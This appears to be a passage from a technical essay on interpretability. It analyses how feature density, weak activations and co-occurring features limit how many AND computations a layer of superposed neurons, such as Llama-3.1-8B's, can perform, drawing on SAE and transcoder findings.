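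The estimate is lenient because it ignores false outputs caused by the other features a neuron reads. But it suggests that density mainly determines how much a layer gains from superposition. The gain shrinks gradually as s rises. Even at s = 200, a layer with one neuron per AND would have typical noise of only about 0.31.

No one seems to have published a count of the ANDs that a language model relies on, and probing for them wouldn't provide one. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Marks that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models' activations. But random weights alone can make such combinations readable. Counting the ANDs in use would require removing them one at a time and measuring the effect on the model's output.

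### Features that a neuron does not use

Fifty features may be active on a token when only a few of them matter to a particular layer. Whether the others count towards s depends on the kind of error. In the designs with shared neurons, one source of false ANDs is a neuron's connection to a third active feature. A feature that takes part in no AND at that layer doesn't need such a connection, so if only 15 of the 50 features took part, s would be 15 for this kind of error. That is below the limit of 24 for every input at 14,336 neurons, but above the limit of 11 from the published error terms.

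The other 35 features remain in the residual stream, and their directions still overlap with the weights of every neuron. The typical interference in a readout is therefore 0.11, the figure for 50 active features, no matter which 15 the layer uses. To avoid this interference, the network would have to erase unused features in earlier layers or keep them orthogonal to everything the layer reads, but it has few separate dimensions for that.

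The available evidence is indirect. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder has 12 to 14 active latents in most middle layers, which is consistent with a layer doing only a little new work on each token. But these latents describe a layer's contributions to MLP outputs, not the features it takes as input.

Some newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that a feature then competes for capacity only with others assigned to the same expert. This reduces the number of different features each expert has to handle, but it does less to reduce the number active at once, because each expert receives all the active features of any token sent to it. Llama-3.1-8B has no experts, so it doesn't get either reduction.

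### Weak activations

L0 ignores how strongly each latent is active. A common way to allow for uneven strengths is the effective count,

(Σa)²/Σa²,

where a runs over the strengths of the active features. It is the number of equally strong features that would have the same sum and the same sum of squares. For 50 features of equal strength it is 50.

Take an invented input with five features at strength 1, 15 at 0.4 and 30 at 0.1. The strengths add up to 14 and their squares to 7.7, so the effective count is 196/7.7, or about 25. L0 is 50. But no single number replaces s in every formula:

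| Quantity | Value | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | Counting active latents |
| Effective count, (Σa)²/Σa² | 25 | Describing how evenly the strengths are spread |
| Sum of strengths, Σa | 14 | Average false reading in the layer of shared neurons |
| Sum of squares, Σa² | 7.7 | Interference in a stored feature at strength 1 |

The sum of strengths matters because when a shared neuron reads one feature of a pair at full strength, it outputs the total strength of the other active features it reads. The average false reading for this input is therefore about what 14 features at full strength would cause, which is between the 10 active features the worked example could handle and the 20 it couldn't.

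Interference harms strong features least. Its typical size in the residual stream is √(7.7/4,096), or 0.043, which is negligible for a feature at strength 1. For a feature at 0.4, it is about as harmful as interference from 48 active features of the same strength. A feature at 0.1 cannot be read reliably, because a threshold at half its strength would mistakenly mark about 4,000 of the 32,768 features as active.

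Weak features can't easily take part in ANDs either. Two features at 0.4 add up to 0.8, which doesn't overcome the bias of −1, so the neuron outputs 0. The network could amplify the features, but this would amplify the interference too. Discounting weak activations makes the limits easier to meet partly because it leaves fewer features to compute with.

There is some evidence that active features in language models vary in strength. Vompa describes language-model activations as "strongly decaying" and those in vision models as flatter. He et al. suggest that their TopK SAEs have a lower L0 than the older kind partly because the TopK rule removes weakly firing latents. If so, many of the older kind's 150 active latents add little interference. A mean L0 isn't enough to calculate an effective count for Llama-3.1-8B.

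### Features that occur together

The limits for typical inputs assume that the active features are chosen at random. In text, related features appear together, which can reduce or increase interference.

Related features tend to have similar directions. He et al. took a latent for major historical events, particularly harmful ones, and collected the latents closest to it from three dictionaries. The group of 36 covered wars, pandemics and other disasters, and the least similar had a cosine of 0.28 with the original latent. This is three times the largest overlap among their random directions. If two such neighbors are on, a readout along the original latent's direction is at least 0.56 even when that latent is off, which is enough to make it look active.

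Overlap can also help. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions because they often appear together, and each then makes the other easier to detect. But the network may also have to process "Christmas in July", where this association is misleading.

A network can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. Garg and colleagues show that a readout only needs to be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions, which may be close together. If each pair of 36 feature directions overlapped by 0.28, a readout for one feature could avoid all interference from the other 35. By a rough calculation, this would raise its interference from all other features by only about 16%. SAE decoder directions show which latents lie close together, but not whether the network reads them in this way.

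A network can also assign features that often occur together to different neurons. In the theory behind the packed circuits in *Rotations in Superposition*, neurons of the same small circuit never share a neuron of the large network, because they are often active together. This is harder with ANDs, since the pairs worth computing are usually those that occur together, and a neuron has to read both features to compute their AND. The network can only keep other features that often occur with the pair away from that neuron.

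An invented example shows the possible gain. Suppose 32,768 features form groups of ten, five whole groups are active at once, and the layer computes the 45 ANDs within each group. Each pair gets four neurons that receive no input from the other features in its group. Each of the 14,336 neurons then serves about 41 pairs, all from different groups. If one feature of a pair were missing, the average false reading would be about 0.1, even with nearly 50 features active. The layer would compute about 147,000 ANDs, about ten times its number of neurons.

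Arranging the wiring by group works if each feature has its own coordinate. But in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each neuron would read 82 overlapping directions, and its noise would be about 1, as large as a true signal. Grouping the wiring removes one kind of error. The network would also have to arrange the feature directions to reduce the noise from overlap. Adler and colleagues saw a small trained network adapt its wiring to features that occur together. There seems to be no direct evidence that language models do this.

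### Average errors and worst cases

Training minimizes an average loss, and a language model's errors on combinations of features that hardly ever occur add little to that average. The limits for typical inputs are therefore more relevant. At Llama-3.1-8B's sizes, using them raises the storage limit from 7 to 49 and the limit for one layer of ANDs from 24 to 120, before constants are included.

Vompa's guarantee holds for any one set of active features, but its probability is over random choices of directions, not over inputs. A trained network's directions are fixed, so bad interference within a common combination of features recurs until training corrects it. A combination that occurs once in a billion tokens creates almost no training pressure to correct its interference.

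Language models seem to tolerate sizeable errors. The SAE reconstruction that raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss by 0.162 left out more than a quarter of the activations' squared length. Replacing activations in the same way in the chat version raised the loss by only 0.090. However, an SAE keeps the strongest parts of the activations, so its reconstruction error differs from random interference, and the test doesn't show how many false ANDs a model could tolerate.

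If models control only their average error, some inputs should make the interference add up. Shi and colleagues review work that connects this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In toy models, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. For deeper trained networks, they describe a correlation between successful attacks and interference in the final readout, which is weaker support.

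A model might also get around the limits on linear readouts by using several layers to estimate the active features, subtract their interference and estimate again. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement this repeated correction, and concludes that language models could store features more densely than a standard SAE can read. With such a method, the width needs to grow only in proportion to s, even for a guarantee on every input. But each round of correction would take up layers that the model could otherwise use for new computation, and the proof that transformers can implement the method is not evidence that they learn it in training.

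Adding a bias and an activation function to a single readout helps much less. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to that case, so the nearly quadratic growth still applies to one ordinary neuron if its output has to be correct on every input.

### Dense and compositional features

Both sides of this argument assume that a model computes mainly with sparse features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues leave open how many features are sparse and suggest that real networks may partly use more compositional representations built from dense features.

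For example, a network could represent the days of the year with 366 sparse features, one for each date. It could instead use two quantities, the month and the day of the month, which both have a value whenever the text mentions a date. If each quantity had its own few dimensions, a limit on the number of active sparse features would not apply to them.

Some evidence fits this picture. Shi and colleagues report that some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces and that some concepts take up several dimensions instead of one direction. Sun and colleagues' dense latents also suggest that some signals are present on a large share of tokens. These findings don't show how much of a model's computation works this way.

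L0 can't show whether the underlying quantities are on-off, because an SAE uses on-off latents even to describe a dense or curved quantity. It might use one latent for each stretch of a curve, with neighboring latents active together near the boundaries. Several active latents would then represent a single quantity, whose exact value could matter more to the next layer than which latents are on. The AND constructions don't cover this case, since their features can only be 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues list features with more than two values, or continuous values, as an extension the theory still needs.
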